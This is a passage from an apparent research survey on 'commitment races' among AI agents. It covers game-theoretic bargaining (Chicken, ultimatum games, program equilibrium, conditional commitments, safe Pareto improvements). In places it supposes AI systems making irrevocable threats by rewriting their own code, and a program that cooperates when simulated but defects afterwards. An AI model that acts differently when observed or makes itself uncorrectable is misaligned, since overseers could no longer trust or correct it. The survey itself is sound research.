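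She loses because the other player knows what she knows. The same is true of A in Chicken, where looking at B's policy harms A only if B foresees that A will look. Claim 5 therefore has a close precedent in the older theory when the knowledge concerns a fact, such as the colour of a card. Schelling's bargainer who cannot receive letters is another case.

### The driver with a blindfold

A reader of the 2019 post objected that any driver can opt out of the race by wearing a blindfold. If B cannot see whether A still has a steering wheel, and A knows this, A gains nothing by throwing it out. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel, so they are back in ordinary Chicken, where each gets −0.1 on average in the symmetric equilibrium. B prefers this to the −1 it would get by giving way to a committed opponent.

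The reader then suggested adding a scanner that beeps if the other car has swerved. Kokotajlo replied that this makes the driver responsive again, so a driver with only a blindfold can beat one who also has a scanner. More generally, he regards refusing to look as a commitment in itself. A blindfolded driver acts on what they believed beforehand and hopes that the other driver will notice and adapt. The blindfold also has to be on and visible before the other driver gets rid of their steering wheel.

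Kokotajlo is right that this is still a race, but it is a milder one. Two drivers who have both put on blindfolds can still swerve, whereas two who have both thrown out their steering wheels are certain to crash. But a blindfolded driver can't avoid someone who is going straight for other reasons, like the crazy predictor.

A program can limit what it learns about its opponent by not running the opponent's code, but it would find it harder to avoid drawing conclusions about the opponent in other ways. While thinking about bargaining in general, it may realise what an opponent of a certain type would demand. To avoid such conclusions, it needs some idea of which lines of thought lead to them, and getting that idea already takes some of the reasoning it is trying to avoid. The opponent could help by making itself hard to predict, for example by acting on random numbers. But it would then have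 trouble committing itself, because a commitment works only if others can predict that the agent will keep it.

### A blurred view of the other's move

In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell found that a first mover's advantage can disappear even if the second mover sees the first move almost perfectly. In the earlier example of two firms whose profit per unit is 12 minus their total output, each produces 4 if they choose simultaneously, but a firm that commits first produces 6, and the other responds with 3.

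Suppose the follower sometimes misreads the leader's output. If the follower is certain that the leader will produce 6, it will treat any other reading as an error and produce 3 whatever it sees. But against a firm that always produces 3, the leader does best to produce 4.5, which earns it 20.25 instead of 18. So 6 and 3 is not an equilibrium. As long as neither firm randomises, the same reasoning rules out everything except 4 and 4, so even a tiny chance of error removes the leader's whole advantage.

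Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997 that the advantage comes back if the firms can randomise. Suppose the leader must produce either 4 or 6, the follower must produce either 3 or 4, and the follower misreads the leader's output 1% of the time. In one equilibrium, the leader produces 6 99% of the time. A reading of 6 is then almost certainly correct, so the follower responds with 3. A reading of 4 is as likely to be a misread 6 as a true 4, so 3 and 4 are equally good responses, and the follower produces 3 about 49% of the time. The leader earns 17.97 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. Van Damme and Hurkens also gave a criterion for choosing among equilibria that selects this one.

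Simulating another agent is also an imperfect way of observing its move, so the dispute bears on claim 5. In Chicken, even the slightest chance of observation error allows an equilibrium in which the second driver goes straight whatever it sees. It is so sure the first driver will swerve that it attributes a missing steering wheel to an observation error, and the first driver, knowing this, does swerve. Firm expectations can thus protect the second driver as a blindfold would. Being earlier in logical time is an advantage only if the other agent trusts its own prediction enough to act on it.

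### What an agent could work out but hasn't

In all these older models, players are ignorant only of facts, such as a card's colour or a rival's output. Standard game theory assumes that players know every consequence of what they know, so it can't represent a player who has all the facts but hasn't yet worked out what follows from them. A player who fit this assumption and had B's code would already know what B was going to do, and would never have a chance to decide to stop thinking.

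Some economists had dropped this assumption well before 2009. In 1987 Ken Binmore modelled players as computing machines that receive descriptions of each other. He concluded that no machine can respond correctly to every possible opponent, using an argument about self-reference like the one that shows no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. His result deals with the endless regress between A and B, but it doesn't establish when either of them should stop reasoning.

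The new part of claim 5 is therefore that an agent can make itself the second mover just by thinking. Claim 6 adds that the agent may think less to avoid this, which is different from the ordinary haste in the timing games. Both ideas go beyond Schelling, but they come mostly from writing on UDT, not from the post that named commitment races.

Neither has become a theorem about two agents. Demski's results on policy selection concern one agent facing a fixed problem. The conflict that Macé and colleagues found is exact, but only Alice chooses between an open and a closed mind, and she discovers, rather than deduces, a kind of opponent she had never considered. A theorem about the race would need a model in which both sides choose how long to think, and which specifies what each further step reveals about the other. It would then have to derive how soon they stop and how often they crash.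 It might contain little that is new. In the crude version with two programs, which can only stop or go on, the answer is the one that game theorists already had for Chicken.

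## Can an agent opt out by refusing unfair demands?

Committing first helps an agent only if the other side then gives way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk and decision theory, relied on this point in a comment on the post *The Commitment Races problem*. He argued that a sensible agent would not reliably give way, so nobody would gain by committing before it did. In his view, races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment.

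### Six dollars out of ten

Yudkowsky's example uses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose the sum is $10 and Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair, but the other player demands $6. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, but could have had $5 for certain by asking for it.

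In general, if the demander's fair share is F and it demands a larger amount D, the agent agrees with a probability slightly below F/D. A demand for $9 would succeed a little less than 56% of the time. The margin below F/D should grow with the demand, so that a greedier demand always earns less on average.

The agent bears nearly all the loss from its refusals. When someone demands $6, it gets $4 five times in six, or $3.33 on average, while the demander still averages almost $5. Always refusing would also deter the demand, but would leave the agent with nothing if the demand came anyway. A reader of a later post proposed the simpler rule of accepting with a probability equal to the fraction offered. That deters greed too, but it accepts $4 only 40% of the time. Yudkowsky's rule uses the highest acceptance probability that still makes the demand unprofitable.

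The later post, *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) by Mikhail Samin, extends the rule to other games. In Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, a fair outcome gives each driver 0. Against a driver who is visibly going straight, the agent should swerve slightly less than 10 times in 11. Over 11 games, the other driver then wins 1 about ten times and loses 10 about once, so gains nothing on average. The agent averages about −1.82, which is worse than the −1 it would get by always swerving but much better than the −10 it would get by never swerving.

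At the moment of decision, though, the agent would do better to take the $4 or to swerve. Its refusal is therefore a threat in Schelling's sense, something it would rather not carry out, and is not subgame perfect unless something holds the agent to it. An agent that follows the rule has not opted out of commitment, because it has committed itself to a way of responding.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

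The rule takes the fair share as given. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) had already considered agents that honestly disagree about what is fair. He proposed that an agent accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also gets less than it would under the bargain the agent considers fair. In his example, two agents get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. If one thinks it deserves 13 and the other deserves 11, they might settle on 11 and 10. The agent that asked for more gains nothing by it, and both still get more than 8.

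The randomised rule makes war less likely between Kokotajlo's two AIs, which have ten units to divide. Suppose the first proposes 6.25 units for itself and 3.75 for the second. The second thinks the first deserves 5, so it accepts with a probability just under 5/6.25, or 80%. If the second instead proposes five units each, the first thinks the second deserves only 3.75, so it accepts with a probability just under 3.75/5, or 75%. War follows in just over a fifth of cases when the first proposes and just over a quarter when the second does, whereas it was certain in Kokotajlo's version. If both propose at once and each decides independently whether to accept the other's proposal, both refuse only about 5% of the time.

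The more the players disagree about what is fair, the more they lose. In the next table, two players divide $10, each claims the same amount as its fair share, and one of them makes a single proposal.

| Share each considers fair for itself | Chance of agreement | Chance that both get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| $5.50 | 82% | 18% |
| $6 | 67% | 33% |
| $7 | 43% | 57% |
| $9 | 11% | 89% |

One of Samin's readers worried that real bargains have so many dimensions that agents' ideas of fairness could differ widely, and that the rule might then waste almost as much as never giving in. Agents could avoid this by revising their ideas of fairness after repeated refusals, but then others could shift those ideas by refusing. Samin thinks an agent dealing with strangers probably shouldn't revise its idea of fairness, and certainly not towards anything lopsided. An agent that doesn't revise has to accept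 losses like those in the table.

Second offers cause another difficulty. Suppose someone demands $9, knowing they can ask for $5 if the agent refuses. They get $9 about five times in nine and $5 otherwise, for an average of $7.22. The agent could refuse to consider a second offer, but then it would miss good deals whenever the other side had a real reason to improve its offer. Samin suggests always rejecting the opening offers, explaining the rule, and tossing the coin only over the final offer. But the agent then needs a way to tell which offer is final.

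### Not a consequentialist, and not yet a theory

Kokotajlo accepted the reply but thought his argument still held. He had claimed only that consequentialists get into races. An agent that turns down $4 to discourage unfair demands takes into account how its options came about, so it isn't a consequentialist in his sense. He agreed that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle such cases well, but he was less sure that the AI systems people actually build would. Experts asked today for an account of rationality would describe agents that play best responses. A system might also learn to think this way early on, because it works well when no other agents are involved, and already be in a race by the time it could change itself.

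He later gave a reason for optimism. Agents that understand the problem have a motive to stop being consequentialists, and both people and AI systems are likely to start out with some learned defences against exploitation. As more agents have such defences, bullies gain less. This greatly narrows his original claim, to a warning about one kind of agent that he doesn't expect to be common or to last.

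Wei Dai doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and, like others, had got stuck. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Dai found it just as plausible that agents would race as cleverly as they could, or mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky replied that he too saw a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and that he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

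A case from the discussion of Samin's post shows why generalising is hard. A driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder that rolls onto the road. But if the agent always swerves for boulders, anyone who wants it to swerve has a reason to send one, or to become as unresponsive as one. Samin answers that the agent should swerve for natural boulders but not for those that someone set rolling to influence it. To follow this advice, the agent has to find out why it faces the choice. It also has to know what the other side stands to gain to work out the odds.

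*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) offers a partial formal theory. Each player specifies the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The paper proves that if these sets meet a certain continuity condition, they always have at least one outcome in common, so the players can reach agreement. They choose a shared outcome that no other shared outcome improves on for everyone. In one example, two players would get 1 each by cooperating fully and 0 each by not cooperating at all, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8. If each player lowers what it will allow the other by 0.1 for every unit it falls short of 1.1 itself, they end up with about 0.77 each. The theorem takes the players' ideas of fairness and their willingness to use the procedure as given, so it doesn't provide what Dai wanted, a theory of choice from which the refusal would follow.

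### Whose standard of fairness?

In the discussion of his post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto raised a related objection, telling Yudkowsky that he had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would converge on ideas of fairness that let them coordinate.

Without such convergence, each side can use the rule against the other's standard. Suppose A considers $5 each fair, while B thinks it deserves $6. Each then sees the other's demand as greedy. B thinks A deserves only $4, so it accepts A's demand for $5 with a probability just under 4/5. B can argue, as A does, that accepting more often would encourage people to overstate what they deserve. A's standard also costs it money if B never lowers its demand, because A then averages $3.33, when it would have had $4 every time if it had considered $6 for B fair.

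Another of Samin's readers described the symmetry in terms of threats. The target wants a policy that doesn't depend on what the threatener does, so that the threatener will adapt to it, but the threatener wants the same thing in reverse. The rule itself doesn't break the tie. Something else, such as cooperation among targets, might break it in their favour, but other factors could favour threateners.

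### Demands made before anyone knew the rule

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, objected that the rule protects an agent only from demanders who respond to it. Some will have bound themselves earlier, when they expected to meet agents with a different policy, and may refuse to revise that expectation for fear of weakening their position. Kokotajlo replied that such a demander doesn't *exploit* an agent that refuses, because it gains nothing. But he granted that the agent may still suffer badly, and the two largely agreed. DiGiovanni added that the demander isn't necessarily stupid, since its commitment may have been a good bet at the time. He expects such commitments to be rare because he thinks only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would want to make them.

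The same point came up in 2026, in the comments on a research agenda about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off. Samin wrote that smart agents would solve the problem without much special theory, citing his own post. DiGiovanni, who wrote the agenda, answered that the post shows only that it would be irrational to threaten someone *known* to follow the rule. The threatener may have committed itself when it expected the other side to do something else.

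How much this matters depends on how many demanders respond to the randomised rule. Suppose that those who respond will ask for $5 from an agent that follows the rule but $6 from one that always gives in, and that the rest have already bound themselves to demand $6. An agent that always gives in gets $4 from everyone. One that follows the rule gets $5 from the first group and an average of $3.33 from the second, so the rule is better than giving in if more than 40% of demanders respond. Always refusing is better than giving in only if more than 80% do. If the demand is $9, the thresholds fall to 10% and 20%, because an agent that gives in gets only $1. The randomised rule needs half as many responsive demanders as always refusing does, and it can be a good policy even when many demanders are already bound.

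The rule is a weaker deterrent, however, when demanders are unsure whom they will meet. Someone who demands $9 gets nearly $5 on average from an agent that follows the rule, and $9 from an agent that always gives in. If even one agent in ten always gives in, the demand is worth about $5.40 on average, more than the $5 from asking for a fair share. To deter it, the other nine would have to lower their acceptance rate from 56% to about 50%. If they always refused, the demander would get only 90 cents on average. Yudkowsky remarked in the 2013 discussion that the penalty must be steep enough that a few exploitable agents don't make it worthwhile for everyone to ask for more. But an agent can set the right penalty only if it knows what the demander expects, and if the demander thinks that more than five agents in nine always give in, no penalty will deter the demand.

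A rule of refusing unfair demands deters a demander that learns of the rule, or predicts it, before fixing its demand, so it still matters who commits first. An agent that adopts the rule therefore has a reason to do so early and visibly, and the same motive drives commitment races. Kokotajlo made this point himself, writing that commitments against exploitation reward the first mover just as exploitative ones do.

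### Parfit's island

The philosopher Derek Parfit had considered both sides of this dispute in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even when doing so harms him, and he threatens the other with a bomb to make him work for him. The victim can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats. Parfit thinks this change would be rational, because the threatener would then have no reason to go on threatening.

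But one day the threatener forgets that the other man now ignores threats. He demands a coconut and threatens to blow up the island. The other man refuses, knowing what will follow, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but irrational to act on it in this case. He was arguing against David Gauthier, who held that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Yudkowsky sides with Gauthier, since he regards the refusal itself as rational. Kokotajlo avoids the argument over what to call rational by saying that such an agent isn't a consequentialist.

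Whichever side is right, the island in Parfit's story still blows up, because the threatener is mistaken about the other's policy. DiGiovanni's objection has the same form, except that the threatener makes the mistake by committing early rather than through forgetfulness.

The randomised rule does improve on ignoring every threat. If the threatener values the coconut at 1 and his own life at 1,000, the victim can hand over the coconut 999 times in 1,000 and the threatener will still lose on average by making the threat. A single threat from a forgetful threatener would then almost certainly kill no one, but a thousand such threats would more likely than not end in both men's deaths.

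### A chapter number for Schelling

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked his readers whether his principle of negotiation was already in the literature. Someone had suggested Schelling to him, but without a chapter number. One reader then proposed a randomised version: accepting the bargain of 11 and 13 with 80% probability, so that the other side would average 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as under the fair bargain. Another comment added that the other side could be left with slightly less than that. The discussion therefore contained the whole rule six years before Kokotajlo named commitment races.

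In Chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, "Randomization of Promises and Threats", Schelling argues that a threat may be larger than it needs to be, and that the threatener can reduce it by carrying it out only with some probability. He should choose a probability just high enough to deter, because he may have to suffer the consequences if the threat fails. Yudkowsky's rule applies this reasoning to the threat of refusing a deal. Larger demands are also less likely to succeed in Nash's smoothed demand game, but there the probability comes from uncertainty about the pie rather than from a player's choice.

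Schelling did not tie the probability to a fair share. Doing so is a useful addition because it lets two agents with different ideas of fairness use the same rule and still usually agree. Once the fair share is given, the addition follows from Schelling's argument in one line of algebra, but neither he nor Yudkowsky explains where the fair share comes from.

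## Do conditional or delayed commitments end the race?

An agent that follows Yudkowsky's rule has made a *conditional* commitment, meaning that what it is bound to do depends on what the other side does or has committed to. Game theorists had studied such commitments for almost fifty years before Kokotajlo's post, and had found that they can achieve things that unconditional commitments can't.

### Programs that read each other

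The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both defect and get 1, though both would have got 3 by cooperating. If A commits first to cooperating, B still defects and A gets 0. As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out, no one-sided commitment in this game leads both players to cooperate.

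*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004) changes the game so that each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Game theorists now call this a *program game*. Suppose both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is the same as this one, otherwise defect". The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

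Each program only compares two texts, character by character, without running the other program, so it avoids the endless loop in which A simulates B simulating A. The idea predates Tennenholtz. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) trace the matching program to work by McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

The trick also works in Chicken. If both drivers submit "swerve if the other program is the same as this one, otherwise go straight", both swerve and get 0. A driver who submits something else gets −1 at best. But if the two texts differ by a single character, both programs go straight and the drivers crash, getting −10 each. A mismatch is less harmful in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it returns the players to the 1 each that they would have had anyway.

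A milder punishment reduces this danger. Tennenholtz allows a program to choose at random, and going straight just over one time in eleven is enough to make submitting a different program unprofitable. Two programs of this kind that fail to match would crash less than 1% of the time.

AI systems built for different purposes will rarely have identical code, so other researchers have designed programs that can cooperate without it. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) do this by proving things about each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simpler program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its opponent's move. Two copies of this program simulate each other in a long chain, but each simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain by cooperating. Each program further up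 then copies that move, so both players cooperate.

### Howard's metagames

Nigel Howard (a different Howard) had found a cooperative equilibrium by a less direct method in 1971. He wanted each player to be able to match the other's choice, but two players who choose at the same time can't both react to each other. So he arranged their reactions in levels and called the result a metagame.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B first chooses one of four rules for reacting to A's move: always cooperate, always defect, match it, or do the opposite. A then chooses a rule for reacting to B's rule. If B chooses to match and A chooses to cooperate only if B matches, both cooperate. If B switches to another rule, A defects and B gets at most 1. If A instead defects when B matches, B defects too and A gets 1.

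Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, called this solution descriptive rather than normative. The model found few applications, perhaps because the levels go on forever and soon become unwieldy. But Schelling (1980), who complained that game theorists neglected practical problems, named Howard as a notable exception.

Howard's levels are also somewhat relevant to claim 5. They order the players' reactions by who takes account of whom, not by clock time, and this is close to the idea of logical time. But the analyst fixes the levels, so a player can't move to an earlier one by thinking less.

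### What conditional commitments can achieve

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) replaced Howard's levels with something simpler. Each player chooses a "device" that picks a move based on which device the other player has chosen. A device can't react to the other player's move itself, because that leads to contradictions. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements.

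The paper illustrates the idea with a divorce. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with other flexible lawyers. If the payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, neither spouse can do better than to hire a flexible lawyer, and the lawyers cooperate.

The theorem covers every two-player game with a finite number of moves. If an outcome of such a game, or a random mixture of outcomes, gives each player at least what that player can guarantee whatever the other does, then some pair of commitment devices produces it in equilibrium. The players can still choose to play without a device, so nobody has to force them to commit.

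Mixtures matter because some things can't be shared. Kalai and colleagues imagine two parents who both want custody of a child. Each puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, along with a contract that gives custody to the first parent if the numbers match and to the second if they don't. A parent who picks a number at random has an even chance of custody whatever the other does, so the parents don't need an outsider to toss a coin.

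### Why the division stays open

In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, each side can secure 40 by waiting, whatever the other does. The commitment folk theorem therefore implies that every division between 60–40 and 40–60 is an equilibrium with conditional commitments. These include the even split, which is better for both sides than a race that leaves each with 40 on average. But the race's wasteful result is also an equilibrium, since it gives each side as much as it could secure by waiting.

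In *Commitment Design*, a draft marked "preliminary and incomplete", Xiong (2018) claims that a well-designed protocol for making commitments can always achieve an efficient outcome, one that can't be improved for one player without harming another. Such a protocol would prevent the waste but wouldn't settle the division, because 60–40 and 40–60 splits are both efficient.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They compare their players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office, where each can sign any of many contracts and the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two will probably choose the same contract if they can talk beforehand, but it is hard to see how they would without communicating.

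Kokotajlo's two AIs would be in trouble for this reason. Suppose each replaces its fixed demand with a conditional program. The first program accepts 6.25 units for itself and 3.75 for the other AI if the other program accepts that too, and otherwise fights. The second does the same for a division of five units each. Neither condition is met, and the war follows as before. The more tolerant programs help when two agents have written the same agreement in different code, but these two want different agreements. (*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) belongs to a line of work that tries to soften such clashes without first settling the division.)

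Agents can also race to commit to programs instead of moves. In an equilibrium of a program game, each player's program is a best response to the other's, as if each player had correctly guessed the other's program. If A can publish its program while B is still writing, A can publish one that always demands 60, and the best program B can write accepts 40. B can prevent this only by first publishing a program that would refuse the demand. So conditional commitments widen the range of agreements agents can keep, but they don't remove the advantage of committing first.

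### Commitments to share secrets

Two sides that would agree on a fair division may still fight because one of them is hiding information. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the theory to such cases. Their main example is a dispute over territory in which country 1 makes an offer and country 2 either accepts or goes to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

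Suppose, for example, that the territory is worth 100, a war costs each side 10, and country 2 would win with a probability of 70% if it is strong and 30% if it is weak. War is worth 60 to a strong country 2 and 20 to a weak one. If country 1 offers 60, it always avoids war and keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak opponent accepts and country 1 keeps 80, while a strong one fights, which leaves country 1 with 20 on average. If both types are equally likely, the low offer is worth 50 to country 1 on average, so country 1 makes it and war happens half the time.

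A strong country 2 could invite inspectors, but in the example they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. Even if country 1 responded to the inspection by offering 60, country 2 would be no better off than in a war and would have revealed the weak point, so it keeps the inspectors out.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, a device discloses the secret only to another device that has committed to using it in an agreed way. Country 2's device might admit inspectors only if country 1's device is committed to leaving the weak point alone and to offering 65 to a strong opponent and 20 to a weak one. The countries then never go to war, and country 1 gets 57.5 on average instead of 50. A strong country 2 gets 65 instead of 60, and a weak one gets 20 as before.

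They prove that devices of this kind can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player, knowing its own secret, at least what it could expect if the others tried to punish it. An earlier theorem by Forges, in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), covered only outcomes in which nobody would gain by lying about their secret. It does not cover the agreement above, because a weak country 2 would gain by claiming to be strong and collecting 65. The agreement works here because the inspectors can check that claim.

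The result assumes that each device can read the others, that nobody can fake a disclosure, and that the players trust a common source of random numbers. In the basic version, a device recognises only an exact match, as Tennenholtz's program does. A second version uses programs that simulate each other, so partners no longer have to match exactly, but an opponent can then exploit them slightly. The theorem also gives no reason why a strong country should get 65 rather than 61, so the two countries could still race to name the figure.

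### A steering wheel that comes back

All of these devices have to read each other. The boomerang protocol, proposed on the forums where people discuss commitment races, requires less. It relies on a shared register, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records when each agent publishes a commitment. Each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and the agent can withdraw it until then.

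Suppose the delay is a minute. Alice commits to going straight, and a second later Bob does the same because he hasn't yet seen her commitment. Alice's commitment becomes final first. The rules let Bob make his final decision depend on hers, but not the other way round, so he can decide to withdraw his commitment if she doesn't withdraw hers. She doesn't, so he swerves and they avoid a crash.

The agents have to keep their final decisions secret until the delay is over. If Bob could announce early that he would never withdraw, the two would race to make that announcement. Each agent therefore sends the register a scrambled version of its decision, which it can't change later and nobody else can read. To prevent the same race, nobody can shorten the delay, and anyone who learns an agent's decision early can cancel that agent's commitment.

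In the protocol's own example, each driver loses 100 in a crash, gains 10 by going straight alone and loses 20 by swerving. Bob could refuse to withdraw, but he would expect to do better that way only if he thought the chance of Alice withdrawing was above 8/11, or about 73%. She has little reason to withdraw when he can so easily protect himself. A further rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later offer from Bob, so the terms of a hasty commitment don't have to be final. He might offer to declare her the braver driver and pay her one unit if they both stop. He then loses 1 instead of 20, and she gains 11 instead of 10.

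Alice can ignore Bob if he tries to talk her out of her commitment before it is final, because he can't make her withdraw and will do best to give way once it is final. This is a reply to the objection that she would be better off with a real commitment than with one he could talk her out of.

The protocol deals much better with claim 3, about clashes between commitments made in ignorance, than with claim 2, about the hurry to commit. In the earlier case where the chance to commit arrives suddenly, a register that settled every near-tie would raise each side's average payoff from 40 to 50. But the first side to publish still wins, so both still want to be first. If publishing early harms the sides, as in the ten-month rush, the protocol won't prevent that harm. Its designer accepts that one race remains, at the very beginning. Schelling's footnote about drivers who compete to be insured describes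 the same kind of race.

The register works only if agents find it easier or more convincing to commit through it than outside it, which its designer considers the hardest part. An AI system that can bind itself by rewriting its own code doesn't need a register, and it can't take back a commitment made that way. An agent could also exploit a loophole by letting a trusted go-between submit its decision and then announce that decision without giving anyone proof of it. Because the register orders commitments by time, it can't help an agent that works out another's commitment before anyone publishes it. The protocol is still a sketch and has no formal analysis.

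### No hurry after all?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, attacked claim 6 ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It argued that agents have no reason to commit before they have thought enough, because neither of the deadlines they face is urgent. An agent must commit before it simulates the other side and sees that side's commitment, but it can choose when to run the simulation. The only other deadline comes when the agent has thought for so long that nobody else has enough computing power to simulate it.

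Two careful agents would then commit without looking at each other's commitments, as in Nash's demand game. To keep a small misjudgement from being disastrous, the post proposes graded punishment. Suppose two sides are dividing a pie of 100 and each has committed to taking 51. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49, plus another half unit of the other's share for every unit its own share falls below 51. Both end up with 47, whereas in Nash's game both would get nothing.

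The second part of the punishment is meant to deter sides from gambling on a high demand. Without it, a side could demand 70 in the hope that the other would ask for only 30. If the other side demanded 51 instead, the first would still get 49, as much as it could have got by asking for less.

With both parts in place, a side that demands one more unit gains one if the other side has left that unit unclaimed, and loses one if not. A side should therefore raise its demand until the chance of an overlap is one half. Overlaps will be common, but they will destroy little as long as both sides guess each other's demands well. If both demand 60, they are left with 20 each, and if both demand two thirds of the pie, they destroy all of it. Any pair of demands that adds up to 100 is still an equilibrium, as in Nash's game, so this method limits the damage but does not determine the division.

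On 13 April the post's author gave the plan a 75% chance of working. The doubt was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it. On 16 April the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" involving agents that have made themselves unable to respond to anything, so that others can only accept their demand or suffer. The discussion compares these agents to rocks with an ultimatum.

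Under the plan, an agent never gives in to a rock, but it could add an exception for any rock that made its demand without realising that the agent would give in. The exception saves the agent from a damaging clash, and it seems to encourage nobody to become a rock, since it excludes everyone who was counting on it. But if careful agents all reason this way, an agent can win by turning itself into a rock, provided it doesn't know that this wins. This rewards agents for committing before they have thought about how others will respond, so the exception brings back claim 6.

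Another reader had argued that refusing an unfair demand punishes the earlier decision to make it, whether or not the rock can still respond. If most rocks were once unfair negotiators hiding their origins, others would learn to distrust all rocks, and the disguise would stop working. The author came to think this might be the better account, though it requires a simple agent's choice to depend somehow on how a much more complex agent would respond. The author suggested that a complex mind might be built from simpler pieces of reasoning that the simple agent could imagine, but wasn't sure. The post now claims only that graded punishment keeps a small overlap from escalating.

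### What it takes to believe a program

Claim 4 is that AI systems could commit both more firmly and more credibly than people. A system that deletes its ability to back down has committed itself firmly, but the commitment isn't credible unless other agents have good reason to believe it. The Soviet Union has this problem in *Dr. Strangelove*, where its doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because it was kept secret.

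To check a program's commitment, another agent must be able to read the program and work out what it will do in the relevant situation. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that it is also hard to show that the code an agent has shared is the code that governs its behaviour. The program also must not be able to tell a simulation from the real interaction, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards. The commitment is also weak if the system's owner can quietly replace the program later. The other side could then pay the owner to do so, as the seller could pay off the third party to the bet in Schelling's house sale.

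Reading an agent's code can reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the code for private information. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other in full and report only what the agents' commitment devices decide. If a copy tried to pass on anything else, the environment would delete everything inside it.

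A program of a few lines, like Tennenholtz's, could pass such checks. Neural networks are much harder to check, because their commitments may be implicit in millions or billions of numbers, and reading those numbers doesn't reveal what a network would do. Copies of one AI system could still use the matching rule if they also had the same instructions and surrounding software, since two parties can easily confirm that their networks are identical. But DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately prepared for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also warns that revealing source code may be impractical.

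Written instructions are easier to audit. An AI system might publish its owner's orders, much as Schelling's delegate can show his instructions. A reader can understand the orders, but has to trust that the system will follow them and that the owner hasn't added others. A record of past behaviour would help show that the system follows its orders, but there is no such record for a commitment to start a war.

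Delegation to a simpler agent looks more promising. An AI system could lodge a deposit with a short program that it can't alter and that would pay the deposit to someone else if the system broke its commitment. Others would need to check only the program. But this works only for breaches that the program can detect and stakes that it can hold. People could also use the same device, so it gives AI systems no special advantage in making commitments, except perhaps speed.

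DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither AI systems nor human institutions had the degree of transparency and conditional commitment that their result requires. Claim 4 is therefore a forecast, and its half about firm commitments is easier to fulfil than its half about credible ones. A system can commit firmly if it can change itself or hand control to something rigid. Credible commitments require verification methods that exist for short programs but not for the large networks people build.

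If those methods do arrive, they may make the race worse before they help to end it. An agent that always demands 60 only has to convince others that it will. An agent with a conditional commitment has to convince others of its commitment and also understand the other side's program, which is the harder task when the program is as complicated as a neural network.

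## Are safe Pareto improvements a new result, and did the coinage lead to them?

Conditional programs did not save Kokotajlo's two AIs, because each would make peace only on its own terms. Another approach leaves the terms in dispute and changes what happens when the two sides fail to agree. Suppose countries A and B both want a territory worth 100, a war would do 10 worth of damage to each, and A would have a 70% chance of winning. War is then worth 60 to A and 20 to B. The countries could instead tell their negotiators that, if the talks fail, a lottery will give A a 70% chance of getting the territory and B a 30% chance. Failure is then worth 70 to A and 30 to B, so both do better than they would in a war, without having to lower their demands.

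This lottery, an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, is a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI): a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. (A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.)

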